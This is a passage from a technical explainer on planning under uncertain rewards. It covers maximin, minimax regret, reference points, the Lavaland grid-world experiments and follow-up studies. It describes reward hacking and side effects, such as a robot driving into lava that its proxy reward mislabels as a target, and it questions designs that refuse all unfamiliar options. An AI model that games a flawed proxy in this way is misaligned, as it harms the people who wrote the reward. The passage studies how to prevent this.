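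Memory didn't help with uncertain rewards because the agent sees which states it reaches but not the true reward it earns. Alice's robot, for example, cannot observe the lava's true reward. In the example with one state and two actions, an agent that could see its rewards would know the right candidate after one action. With the same discount factor, its guaranteed total would rise from 5 to 9.5.

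Planning can also take more computation when the transitions are uncertain than when only the reward is. If only the reward is uncertain, the robot finds a policy's worst case by computing the policy's score under each candidate and taking the lowest. With a general set of transition probabilities, even finding the worst case can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Changing the reward doesn't affect the occupancies, but changing the transitions does, and the effects of successive steps multiply.

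Researchers usually make the problem manageable by assuming rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. A planner can then find the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément's results for uncertain rewards don't need this assumption, which fits Alice's problem poorly. Rectangularity would allow one lava tile to be worth −20 and the next one +20, but each of the robot's candidates gives all lava the same weight.

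### Starting points and changes of plan

When the candidates link the rewards in different states, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Grand-Clément shows this with an agent that makes one choice in one of two states, left or right. The rewards depend on a number t between 0 and 1 that the agent doesn't know. On the left, the sensible action earns 1 − t and the only other action earns −1. On the right, the agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn 2t − 1.

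| Choice | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, sensible action | 1 | 0 |
| Right, play safe | 0 | 0 |
| Right, gamble | −1 | 1 |

An agent that starts on the right should play safe, because the gamble could lose a point. Now suppose a fair coin decides where the agent starts, and it must choose its policy before the toss. If it always plays safe on the right, its guarantee is 0, because it earns nothing in either state when t = 1. If it always gambles, its guarantee is also 0, because a loss on the right cancels the gain on the left when t = 0. If it gambles half the time, it earns a quarter of a point on average whatever t is, because the gamble pays off exactly when the left-hand state doesn't.

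This causes trouble for an agent that replans midway. Before the toss, it plans to gamble half the time if it lands on the right. Once there, it applies maximin again and decides to play safe. It has learned where it is but nothing about the reward. Even so, the change of plan reduces its original guarantee from a quarter of a point to nothing. An agent that maximises an average over fixed probabilities doesn't have this problem. As Kovach (2021) observes, someone with a single probability distribution can update it with Bayes' rule, but maxmin expected utility has no obvious update rule.

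Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, has an update rule that avoids the conflict. The theory is for agents that can't model their whole environment accurately. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. When the agent observes something, it scales each environment by how probable the observation was in that environment. It also records the reward it would have received there if it had observed something else, and includes that reward when it looks for the worst case.

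The theory takes the agent's utility function as given, but the same calculation works for candidate rewards. Suppose the agent lands in the right-hand state and gambles with probability g. Landing there had a probability of one half under every t. If t = 0, the left-hand state would have contributed ½ × 1 to the average, so the average is ½ − ½g. If t = 1, the left-hand state would have contributed nothing, so the average is ½g. The lower of these two averages is highest at g = ½, the probability the agent planned before the toss.

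Some people will find it odd that the agent accepts a possible loss on the right because of what it would have earned on the left, where it never went. Accepting that loss makes sense if Alice has a thousand robots, all facing the same t, because about half of them will start on the left and the guarantee covers their combined score. It is less convincing for one robot that makes the choice once. The rule also requires the agent to work out what it would have earned in situations that never arose, which may take a lot of work in a long task. The simplest alternative is to compute the policy once and stick to it, but then the robot can't respond to anything its model left out.

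An infra-Bayesian agent also gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. If every action leads to the same disaster under one hypothesis, that hypothesis lowers every plan's value by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. Under plain maximin, a candidate that gave every route in Alice's example −1,000 would set the lowest score of all three plans, so the robot would have no reason to prefer any of them.

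### One minimum per route or one per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways to take the minimum. The robot can add up a route's score under each candidate and then take the lowest total, as in the examples so far:

max over ξ of min over i of Σₜ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Or it can take the lowest score at every step and add those up:

max over ξ of Σₜ min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state that trajectory ξ visits at step t. The two methods can give different results when the candidate that gives the lowest score varies from state to state. For example, terrain A might score −5 and terrain B +5 under one candidate, with the scores reversed under the other.

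| Part of the route | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on terrain A | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| One step on terrain B | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Both steps together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A route crosses two cells, one worth 5 points and the other −5, but the two candidate reward functions disagree about which is which. If the robot totals the route under each candidate and then takes the minimum, the route scores 0, because the gain cancels the loss under both. If it takes the minimum at each step, the route scores −5 − 5 = −10. Adding a target worth 8 points under both candidates raises these scores to 8 and −2. A robot that can stay put for 0 points would therefore go to the target if it takes the minimum once, but stay put if it takes the minimum at each step.

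The per-step minimum never exceeds the per-route minimum, because it allows a different candidate to be the worst at each step. The two are equal when one candidate is the worst at every step of the route, as in Alice's example, where only the lava weight is uncertain and −20 is the worst value for every lava tile.

The advantage of the per-step method is that it is easy to compute. The robot works out a single pessimistic reward for each state,

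R_min(s) = min over i of Rᵢ(s)

and then solves an ordinary Markov decision process with that reward. Any standard planning method will do. Grand-Clément shows that an ordinary process always has a best policy that uses no randomness and is optimal from every starting state. The robot therefore has no use for coin tosses, and it can replan midway without contradicting itself.

A robot that replans with the per-route method needs to keep track of its score so far under each candidate. Suppose it has just crossed terrain A. If it replans without those scores, crossing terrain B looks like a possible loss of 5, so it stops and ends up with −5 if the first candidate is right. When the scores are included, the robot calculates that crossing B would bring its total to 0 under both candidates.

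The per-step robot loses the connection between states. Its pessimistic reward gives −5 to both terrains, which neither candidate does. Gadot and colleagues prove more generally that when the standard state-by-state method for robust planning is applied to a set that isn't rectangular, it gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set containing the original. That set can be much larger than the original, especially when there are many states. They warn that a self-driving car that plans this way could be too cautious to approach its destination. Regan and Boutilier reject the step-by-step approach for their own criterion, minimax regret, because letting an adversary choose the rewards separately at each stage gives the adversary too much power.

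The per-step score also depends on how the designer divides the world into steps. If the map merged the two patches of terrain into one cell that the robot crosses in a single step, that cell would score 0 under both candidates, and the route's score would rise from −10 to 0 even though the ground had not changed. Despite these drawbacks, the per-step method did better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, in which the robot planned with a limited sample of candidates.

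## The reference point that makes a candidate's objection count

Maximin compares scores from different candidates, so its choice depends on where each candidate's zero lies. In the three-route example, adding 20 points to every plan's score under the −20 candidate doesn't change how that candidate ranks the plans, and the long route still beats the short one by 15. But the short route's scores become 7, 7 and 27, and because its lowest score is now 7 while the long route's is still 2, maximin chooses the short route across the lava.

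Averaging doesn't have this problem. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, adding a constant cᵢ to its scores raises every plan's average by pᵢcᵢ, so the order of the plans doesn't change.

The robot can't infer from Alice's proxy where the zero of each candidate reward function should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed vector φ₀ to all the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. The factor exp(β w·φ₀) appears in both the numerator and the normalising constant, so it cancels. The planner therefore relies on zeros that the inference doesn't determine.

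An engineer can also move the zeros without noticing. Suppose the robot's software records "lava avoided", with 1 for a route that stays off the lava and 0 for a route that crosses it. The same three candidates now give this feature weights of +20, 0 and −20. The short route scores 7 under all of them, and the long route scores 22, 2 and −18. Subtracting 7 from everything gives each plan's score measured against the short route:

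| Plan | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +20 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 15 | −5 | −25 | −25 |
| Stay put | 13 | −7 | −27 | −27 |

Maximin now selects the short route, although the gaps between plans within each column are the same as in the original table. Wherever the zeros were placed, it would never select staying put, because the long route scores 2 points higher than staying put under every candidate.

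Rescaling a candidate can change the choice too. Suppose plan P scores 2 under one candidate and 6 under another, while plan Q scores 3 under both. Maximin chooses Q. If we multiply the first candidate's scores by four, P scores 8 and 6, Q scores 12 and 3, and maximin chooses P. The same rescaling also changes the choice under averaging with equal probabilities, from P to Q.

The robot can't learn much about scale from Alice's proxy either. In the original probability model, β and the weights appear only as a product, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. The robot therefore can't tell whether Alice cares a lot or is careful when she writes rewards.

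### When one candidate can block a plan

Suppose the designer picks a default plan d and measures every other plan against it, so that d scores 0 under every candidate. The lowest score of d is then 0, and maximin strictly prefers another plan π only if π's lowest score is above 0. With a finite set of candidates, this means

J(π, Rᵢ) > J(d, Rᵢ) for every i

A single candidate reward function that rates π no better than the default is enough to block π, however large the gains under the others. Rescaling can't remove the block, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Scale affects only the choice among plans that pass the test.

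The rule protects whatever the default is. If the default is the short route, the candidates with weights 0 and +20 block the detour.

If the agent may randomise, π can also be a mixture of plans. The duality result for maximin then implies that the agent has no reason to leave the default exactly when the default is the best plan for some probability-weighted average of the candidates. One of the two unfamiliar shortcuts scored −8 under the first candidate and +12 under the second, and the other scored the reverse. If the first candidate has probability p, the shortcuts average 12 − 20p and 20p − 8. Staying put is best only if neither average is positive, which requires p to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. No p satisfies both, so the linear program returned a coin toss instead of staying put.

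### Three reference points for Alice's robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a constant cᵢ from each candidate's scores, so the robot looks for the trajectory ξ with the highest minimum of wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ across the candidates. They consider three ways to set the constants.

The simplest reference point is the initial state, which is given a feature vector of zero. If the candidate reward functions assign widely different values to every route, the robot tries to stay where it is. This suits a robot that can safely stand still, but not a car in motorway traffic.

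The constants can also come from the average features of the training run, with cᵢ = wᵢ·φ̃. The robot then defaults to trying to reproduce what it would have experienced in training. Suppose the target was six dirt steps away in training, and the candidates value it at 10 or 7. The trip scored 4 or 1, so it was worthwhile under both. On a new map the target is eight steps away, and the trip scores 2 or −1. Measured against the initial state, the −1 rules out the trip. Measured against training, the trip scores −2 under both candidates, while staying put scores −4 or −1. No plan on this map matches the training run, so the robot can't keep to its default and picks the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall, which is the trip.

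This reference point makes no difference on the three-route map. Training contained no lava and the other weights are known, so every candidate has the same constant and the robot still takes the long route.

The remaining option is the log of the normalising constant from the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

This roughly measures how much reward is available under candidate i. Subtracting it turns a trajectory's score into the log of the probability that a demonstrator with reward wᵢ would produce that trajectory. The robot has no fixed behaviour to fall back on. It chooses the trajectory whose lowest probability across the candidates is highest, so it avoids trajectories that would be very unlikely if one of the candidates were right.

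If the three plans are the only possible trajectories, the constants are about 2.1, 7.0 and 27.0. The plans' lowest scores are then −15.1 for the short route, −25.0 for the long route and −27.0 for staying put, so the robot crosses the lava. Each constant is close to the best score under its candidate, and the +20 candidate's best score is very high. The constants also depend on the number of routes. With only one short route and more than about 22,000 detours as good as the long route, the −20 candidate's constant would be high enough to make the robot choose a detour. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the training average worked best.

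### A demonstrator as the reference point

A person's behaviour can serve as the default if the robot has watched her do the task. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, have the agent maximise its worst-case advantage over a demonstrator:

max over π of min over w of [w·φ_π − w·φ_E]

Here φ_π and φ_E are the expected total discounted features of the agent and the demonstrator. The candidates are all vectors of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The fixed sum sets their scale, and requiring non-negative weights assumes that the designer knows which direction of each feature is good.

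The agent can always copy the demonstrator, which gives an advantage of 0 under every candidate, so the best worst-case advantage, v*, can't be negative. If the true reward is in the set, the agent does at least as well as the demonstrator on average, and it does better if it can improve on her under every candidate. In practice the agent has to estimate φ_E from a limited number of demonstrations, so Syed and Schapire's guarantee allows for a small error and holds only with high probability. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the demonstrator's features instead, so the agent could do neither much worse nor much better than she did.

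In each round, Syed and Schapire's algorithm plans for one set of feature weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the resulting policy compares worst with the demonstrator. After the last round, the agent picks one of the policies at random and follows it throughout.

Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simulator of a three-lane road, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The feature-matching method did the same, while Syed and Schapire's agent drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. When another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, their agent drove at medium speed and did neither.

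The improvement depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. When the designer doesn't know, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If every feature appears in both forms, any change from the demonstrator's average features is bad under some candidate, so v* is 0 and the agent imitates her. Alice's robot doesn't know whether lava is good or bad, so its behavior depends heavily on whether the demonstrator kept off it.

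Their algorithm can also run without a demonstrator if φ_E is set to zero, but the result then depends again on how the features are coded. In the driving test, the slowest speed scored ½, the same as a perfect record on collisions or on staying on the road. Speed could therefore never be the lowest-scoring feature by itself, and the agent avoided all collisions. If the slowest speed had scored 0, the same rule might have led the agent to accept some collisions to go faster.

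The robot also needs a reference point when it learns from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. In the usual model, the probability of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to both has no effect. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward that explains the choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They subtract the average reward of a reference set of trajectories before taking the worst case, and generally recommend taking that set from the trajectories that people compared. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the difference between a good policy's features and the reference.

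### Measuring each candidate against its own best plan

Minimax regret has no common default. It compares a policy with the best one for each candidate and minimises the largest shortfall, or regret:

min over π of max over i of [max over π′ of J(π′, Rᵢ) − J(π, Rᵢ)]

Regan and Boutilier trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it. If the largest regret of the chosen policy is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate. Adding a constant to all of a candidate's scores does not change the regret, because the chosen policy's score and the best policy's score change by the same amount.

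| Plan | Regret at −20 | Regret at 0 | Regret at +20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Long route | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Stay put | 2 | 7 | 27 | 27 |

Under minimax regret, the robot takes the short route across the lava. If it may randomise, it takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise. Its expected regret is then 15p under the −20 candidate and 25(1 − p) under the +20 candidate. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.625, where both are 9.375 and the robot still drives into the lava on five runs out of eight on average.

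*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in deciding whether to give a treatment whose effect is uncertain. If the treatment helps under every hypothesis or harms under every hypothesis, the minimax-regret policy is a definite choice. Otherwise, the policy randomises to balance the regrets of the two possible mistakes. Without randomisation, the policy is to give the treatment when the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible harm.

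For Alice's robot, the short route could be 25 points better than the long one or 15 points worse, so the robot crosses the lava. It would also cross if it averaged over the two extreme candidates with equal probability. With lava weights of −2,000, 0 and +2,000, the largest regret would be 1,995 for the short route and 2,005 for the long one, so it would still cross.

Minimax regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. If the +20 candidate is removed, the largest regrets become 15 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so the robot goes around. The robot therefore enters the lava only because of the +20 candidate. This makes sense if a pot of gold is as likely to be missed as a disaster is to happen, but Alice may think that losing the robot is worse than failing to find gold. Minimax regret can reflect this only through the scale of the candidates. Halving all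 the +20 candidate's scores, for example, would reduce the long route's largest regret to 12.5 and make that route the best choice.

The choice can also depend on plans that the robot doesn't take. Suppose it could fill in a tile of lava, which loses it 6 points for effort and counts as −1 step on lava. This plan scores 14, −6 and −26 under the three candidates. It raises the best score under the −20 candidate from 2 to 14, so the short route's largest regret rises to 27. The long route's stays at 25, so the robot now takes the long route without filling anything in. Halpern and Leung (2015) point out in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that this is a particular difficulty in sequential decisions, because it isn't clear whether opportunities that have passed should still count. If the robot lost its tools before setting off and dropped the lava-filling plan from its calculation,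 it would switch back to the short route.

### Computing regret and comparing it with maximin

With a finite set of candidates, minimax regret is only slightly harder to compute than maximin. The robot first finds the best score J*ᵢ under each candidate, which takes one ordinary planning problem per candidate. It then solves a linear program over occupancies:

minimise δ, subject to

- J*ᵢ − Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ for each candidate i
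- the same flow equations and non-negativity conditions as for maximin

The problem is much harder when the set contains every reward that satisfies certain limits. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that this case is NP-hard. Forbidding randomisation can make the problem hard even for a finite set. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove this for finite sets of models that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

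Regan and Boutilier's method starts with a short list of pairs, each containing a reward and a rival policy. It finds the policy whose maximum regret over the list is smallest, then searches the whole set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the policy's maximum over the list, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the method adds the new pair to the list and repeats. The search takes most of the running time and involves a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Other methods, by Xu and Mannor and by Regan and Boutilier themselves, use a list of all the policies that are optimal for some reward in the set, since the rival with the largest advantage is always one of these. Compiling this list of policies is the slow part, and Oh and Kim's algorithm does it much faster.

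Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions. The agent knew only upper and lower limits for each reward and could ask questions to narrow them. After the same number of questions, minimax regret produced policies much closer to the true optimum than maximin did. It also did better at dividing computing resources between two servers. After the first few questions, the best regret-based method had higher worst-case scores than maximin, although these are what maximin maximises. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions, so not all of the advantage came from the planning rule.

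The set-up also put maximin at a disadvantage. When each reward has separate limits, the worst case for any policy has every reward at its lower limit. Maximin therefore ignores the upper limits, while minimax regret uses both the upper and lower limits.

A more recent comparison comes from language-model training. The proxy there is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small model with each rule, allowing the same amount of error in the reward model, and judged the results with a separate, stronger reward model. The best improvement was 0.79 for worst-case score and 1.43 for worst-case regret, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method with no protection against reward errors. The 1.43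 came from a version that allowed for more error as the model moved away from its starting point. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, better than worst-case score but below GRPO.

Their formulas show why planning for the worst-case score did so badly. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 3 points and another 2, and the errors in the two scores can total up to 2 points. Planning for the worst-case score gives each answer half the time, because the worst error always falls on the more frequent answer. Minimax regret gives the higher-rated answer three quarters of the time, so it keeps more of the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret does at least as well as planning for the worst-case score whenever the ranking is right.

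Both experiments measured average performance on problems without a rare disaster like the lava. They are good evidence that maximin can give up a lot of reward for little benefit, but they don't show that minimax regret is safe when the proxy leaves out a serious harm.

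## What the Lavaland experiments and their successors found

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested for this kind of disaster in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot moves one cell at a time over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava, but the designer has only considered maps without lava.

Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The map generator favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells matched, so terrain tended to form patches. The experimenters measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava. Even with only 5% lava, a ten-cell route that ignored lava would touch it about 40% of the time if the lava cells were scattered independently, though patches make the figure somewhat lower.

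### Four versions of the problem

The side-effect version is close to Alice's problem on the three-route map. The robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava.

In the reward-hacking version, the robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training. On the test maps, the first sensor reads lava as a target and the second reads it as grass, so a robot whose proxy relies on the first sensor may drive to the lava if it is closer than a real target. Suppose a target is worth 10 and grass −1. A lava cell then scores 10 under a candidate that relies on the first sensor and −1 under one that relies on the second, while a real target scores 10 under both. A robot that plans for the worst candidate therefore prefers the real target.

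The other two versions are harder because the robot has no terrain indicators. Each cell gives it 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgets that lava might exist. In the raw-observation version, the experimenters fitted a proxy to these values by linear regression on 1,000 samples of the three known terrains. In the classifier version, a classifier labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns the same values to those labels.

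A robot can be unsure about lava even without a feature that indicates lava. Training roughly fixes the value of an average cell of each known terrain, which puts about three constraints on 50 weights. Lava produces a different pattern of numbers, and candidate reward functions that agree about dirt, grass and targets can disagree widely about lava. When terrain was coded as three colour values, there were too few weights for this disagreement.

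### Lava contact

The experiments compared a robot that maximised the proxy reward as written with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst sampled candidate reward function. The inverse reward design robots used either a sampled or a maximum-entropy approximation of the normalising constant.

With terrain indicators, inverse reward design reduced lava contact in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking versions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot reliably avoids these failures in such simple problems. The raw-observation results were much the same, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The paper shows how often the robot touched lava only in a bar chart without printed values, with a scale that runs to 40% of runs for the versions with indicators and 80% for those without. The discussion of the results doesn't favour either approximation.

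The classifier hurts the literal robot because it has to give every lava cell one of three wrong labels. If a map has 20 lava cells and each has a 10% chance of being labelled a target, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be, giving the robot a reason to drive straight to that cell.

The inference also becomes harder, because the candidates are linear in the 50 raw numbers but the proxy's behaviour depends on the classifier's labels, which are not linear in those numbers. The robot has to find linear rewards that reproduce this behaviour and also work out how much they could differ elsewhere. In the raw-observation version, the proxy is linear in the raw numbers, so a candidate that fits is easy to find. The method struggled most in the classifier version, which is worrying because that version is closest to the story that motivated the method, where Alice also defined her reward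 on the output of a terrain classifier.

Lava contact is also an easy measure to do well on, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The paper illustrates routes that go round the lava and reach a target, but it doesn't report how often the robot reached the target or how much longer its routes were. The main experiment also didn't include a robot that inferred the candidate reward functions and then maximised their average, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the worst-case planning.

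### Which minimum and which reference point

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. The largest difference was between taking the minimum reward at each step and taking it once for the whole route. The per-step minimum was substantially more robust, and they suspect this is because the robot had only a sample of the candidate reward functions. The per-step method works if each terrain gets a low reward from at least one candidate in the sample, whereas the per-route method needs a single candidate that gives a low reward to all of them.

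Suppose three terrains are uncertain, and each sampled candidate has a 10% chance of being pessimistic about any one of them, independently of the others. In a sample of 50, there is a 98% chance that every terrain has at least one pessimistic candidate, but only a 5% chance that at least one candidate is pessimistic about all three. With 5,000 samples, that 5% rises to 99%. If the explanation is right, the advantage of the per-step method should shrink as computing gets cheaper. The method would still ignore how candidates link the rewards of different terrains, which is its main drawback. Lavaland probably did little to expose this drawback, because the test maps added only one unfamiliar terrain.

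The sample size also determines how cautious the robot is. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell relates the sampled minimum to value at risk, the score that a plan has only some small probability of falling below. For a given plan, the lowest of 99 sampled scores has on average 1% of the posterior below it. A robot with 999 samples would guard against cases ten times as rare.

Of the three reference points, the average features from training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the test maps looked like the training maps apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it would have taken in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. They also used this comparison to choose the planner for the main experiment, so the results for the two simpler versions may slightly overstate how well it works.

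Hadfield-Menell presents the reference point as a fix for approximate inference, and argues that with perfect inference the arbitrary zero points would cancel out. That doesn't seem right for worst-case planning. On the three-route map, the robot had every candidate reward function available, and recording "lava avoided" instead of lava still reversed its choice.

### Mud in a simulated village

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) moved the problem to a more realistic setting, a three-dimensional simulation of a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A simulated ground vehicle with a full navigation system learned from demonstrations instead of a written reward. In the demonstrations, a person drove the vehicle by remote control, almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud.

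Each terrain's weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 candidate reward functions for three terrains. Ellis and colleagues tried their method with a uniform prior and with an informed prior, which encodes known preferences between terrains. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which returns a single reward. They ran each method five times on each of three test routes.

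| Method | Time in mud (routes 1, 2, 3) | Path length (routes 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

The robot avoided mud completely on two routes and crossed less of it on the other. On the second route this made the trip more than 60% longer, but on the third the uniform-prior version's trip was slightly shorter than the baseline's.

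The reported weights suggest that these results have an explanation other than risk aversion. The robot uses the lowest possible weight for a terrain, −2, only if the uncertainty about that terrain's weight reaches 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it uses the average. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the pessimistic rule never applied, and the mud weights of −0.69 and −1.25 are averages.

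By Ellis and colleagues' own numbers, mud ranked low because its weight was averaged over a range from −2 to 1, although they attribute the ranking to its high uncertainty. A terrain with no evidence gets about −0.5 on that range, well below the 1 that asphalt got from the demonstrations. The baseline left mud at its starting weight of 0, above grass at −0.30. The experiment supports giving unseen terrain a sensible prior more than it supports planning for the worst candidate reward function.

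A lower threshold would have triggered the rule, but only a threshold between 0.974 and 0.981 would have triggered it for mud alone. With the uniform prior, the uncertainty about grass was 0.974, almost as high as for mud. At a threshold of 0.95, both would have received −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

The simulator also supplied correct terrain labels, so the robot always recognised mud. This makes the test comparable to the Lavaland version with a lava indicator and avoids the classification errors that caused so much trouble in the Lavaland experiments.

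### Later tests on small grids

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares averaging with caution more cleanly, although here too the robot learns from demonstrations. One tile of a small grid has an unknown reward, and the demonstrations fit both a reward that makes crossing it worthwhile and one that doesn't. A robot that plans for the mean reward values moving onto the tile at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses. If it instead maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of moving onto the tile falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round. The inferred distribution is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the planning rule alone. But this is an illustration on a single map, and subtracting standard deviations is a less strict rule than maximin.

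Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, tested inverse reward design on five kinds of grid world, with grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, and report poor results. The person wants the robot to reach a goal and avoid certain cells, but has wrong beliefs about the map, such as where the obstacles are. The robot violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average, depending on the kind and size of grid.

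The method they tested was heavily simplified, though. To avoid computing a posterior, they built one reward directly from the person's proxy. It was positive for cells that every optimal plan on her version of the map would visit, and negative for cells that none would visit. The robot then maximised that reward, without a candidate set or a worst case. The results are therefore better evidence about how badly a single guess can do than about risk-averse planning.

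Mechergui and Sreedharan also show that a designer can be mistaken about what the robot's actions do, as well as forget a terrain. Lavaland leaves this problem out, because its designer understands how the robot moves on the training map and the robot is given the exact map the proxy was meant for. Suppose instead that a person wants the robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but she has the switches mixed up. Any reward that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward that works both in the environment she imagines and in the real one. Their example depends on attaching the reward to pressing a switch. If it could be attached to the safe state itself, one reward would work in both environments.

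### Larger worlds, biased designers and harmless surprises

Direct tests of the full method in richer worlds are hard to find, and one likely reason is the amount of computation required. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify the planning problems the robot must solve during inference as the bottleneck. Listing the candidates, as Ellis and colleagues did, also quickly takes more computation as terrains are added. With four possible weights per terrain, three terrains give 64 candidates, and ten would give more than a million.

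The experimenters drew the proxy rewards at random in the two simpler versions of Lavaland and chose the terrain values themselves in the harder versions. The experiments therefore can't show how well the inference works when people make mistakes in designing rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study systematic errors and to run tests with people. Ratner and colleagues recruited people to design rewards, but their robot maximised the average reward across the candidates, so their study didn't test risk-averse planning.

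Research on demonstrations offers some encouraging evidence about biased people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports tests in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either under various simulated biases or under a bias estimated from real people's demonstrations. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models did lead to large errors, but both results can be right if the size of the modelling error matters. That error may be large for a designer who is always too lenient about grass, because inverse reward design assumes that designers' errors are random.

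The tests also made every unfamiliar terrain bad, so a robot in Lavaland could do well by refusing to enter any kind of cell absent from training. *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability* (2021) does something close to this with a hand-designed neural network in which each neuron responds to a particular kind of tile. Its robot trains on green and brown tiles and avoids the unknown red ones, without inferring any candidate rewards. To show that inferring candidate rewards adds something, a test would need both harmless and harmful new terrain, along with evidence in the proxy that helps to tell them apart.

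The experiments include no harmless new terrain, so they can't measure how much unnecessary caution hurts performance. They don't penalize a robot that would avoid even a pot of gold because it was unfamiliar. Ellis and colleagues do report path lengths, but their measure of risk assumes that the unseen terrain is dangerous. The detour on their second route would have been just as long if the mud had been firm enough to drive on.

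## How worst-case planning keeps an agent near familiar behaviour

The most successful planner in the Lavaland tests compared every route with the average features from training, so it tended to repeat what the robot had done there. For some sets of candidate reward functions, a short formula gives the exact strength of this tendency without the robot having to list any candidates.

### The distance penalty

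Suppose the true weights are the proxy weights w̃ plus an unknown error u, whose length is at most ρ. Let φ_π be the average features under policy π, and φ̃ the average features from training. The policy's gain over training is

(w̃ + u)·(φ_π − φ̃) = w̃·(φ_π − φ̃) + u·(φ_π − φ̃)

Only the last term depends on the error. It is lowest when u has length ρ and points in the opposite direction to φ_π − φ̃, so the worst-case gain is

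w̃·(φ_π − φ̃) − ρ‖φ_π − φ̃‖

The worst-case gain is the proxy gain minus ρ times the distance from the familiar features. This distance is measured in the dual of the norm used for the error in the reward weights. If ρ limits the Euclidean length of the error, the distance is Euclidean too. If each weight can be off by up to ρ separately, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the features. If ρ limits the sum of the absolute errors, the distance is the largest absolute difference in any one feature.

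Suppose the training run reached the target after six steps on dirt, and each of Alice's weights can be off by up to ρ. The short route takes three fewer dirt steps but adds one lava step, so its worst-case gain is 3 − 4ρ. The long route takes two more dirt steps, which gives −2 − 2ρ. The robot goes round the lava once ρ is above 2.5. Staying put gives −4 − 7ρ, the worst of the three, because never moving is very different from driving to the target.

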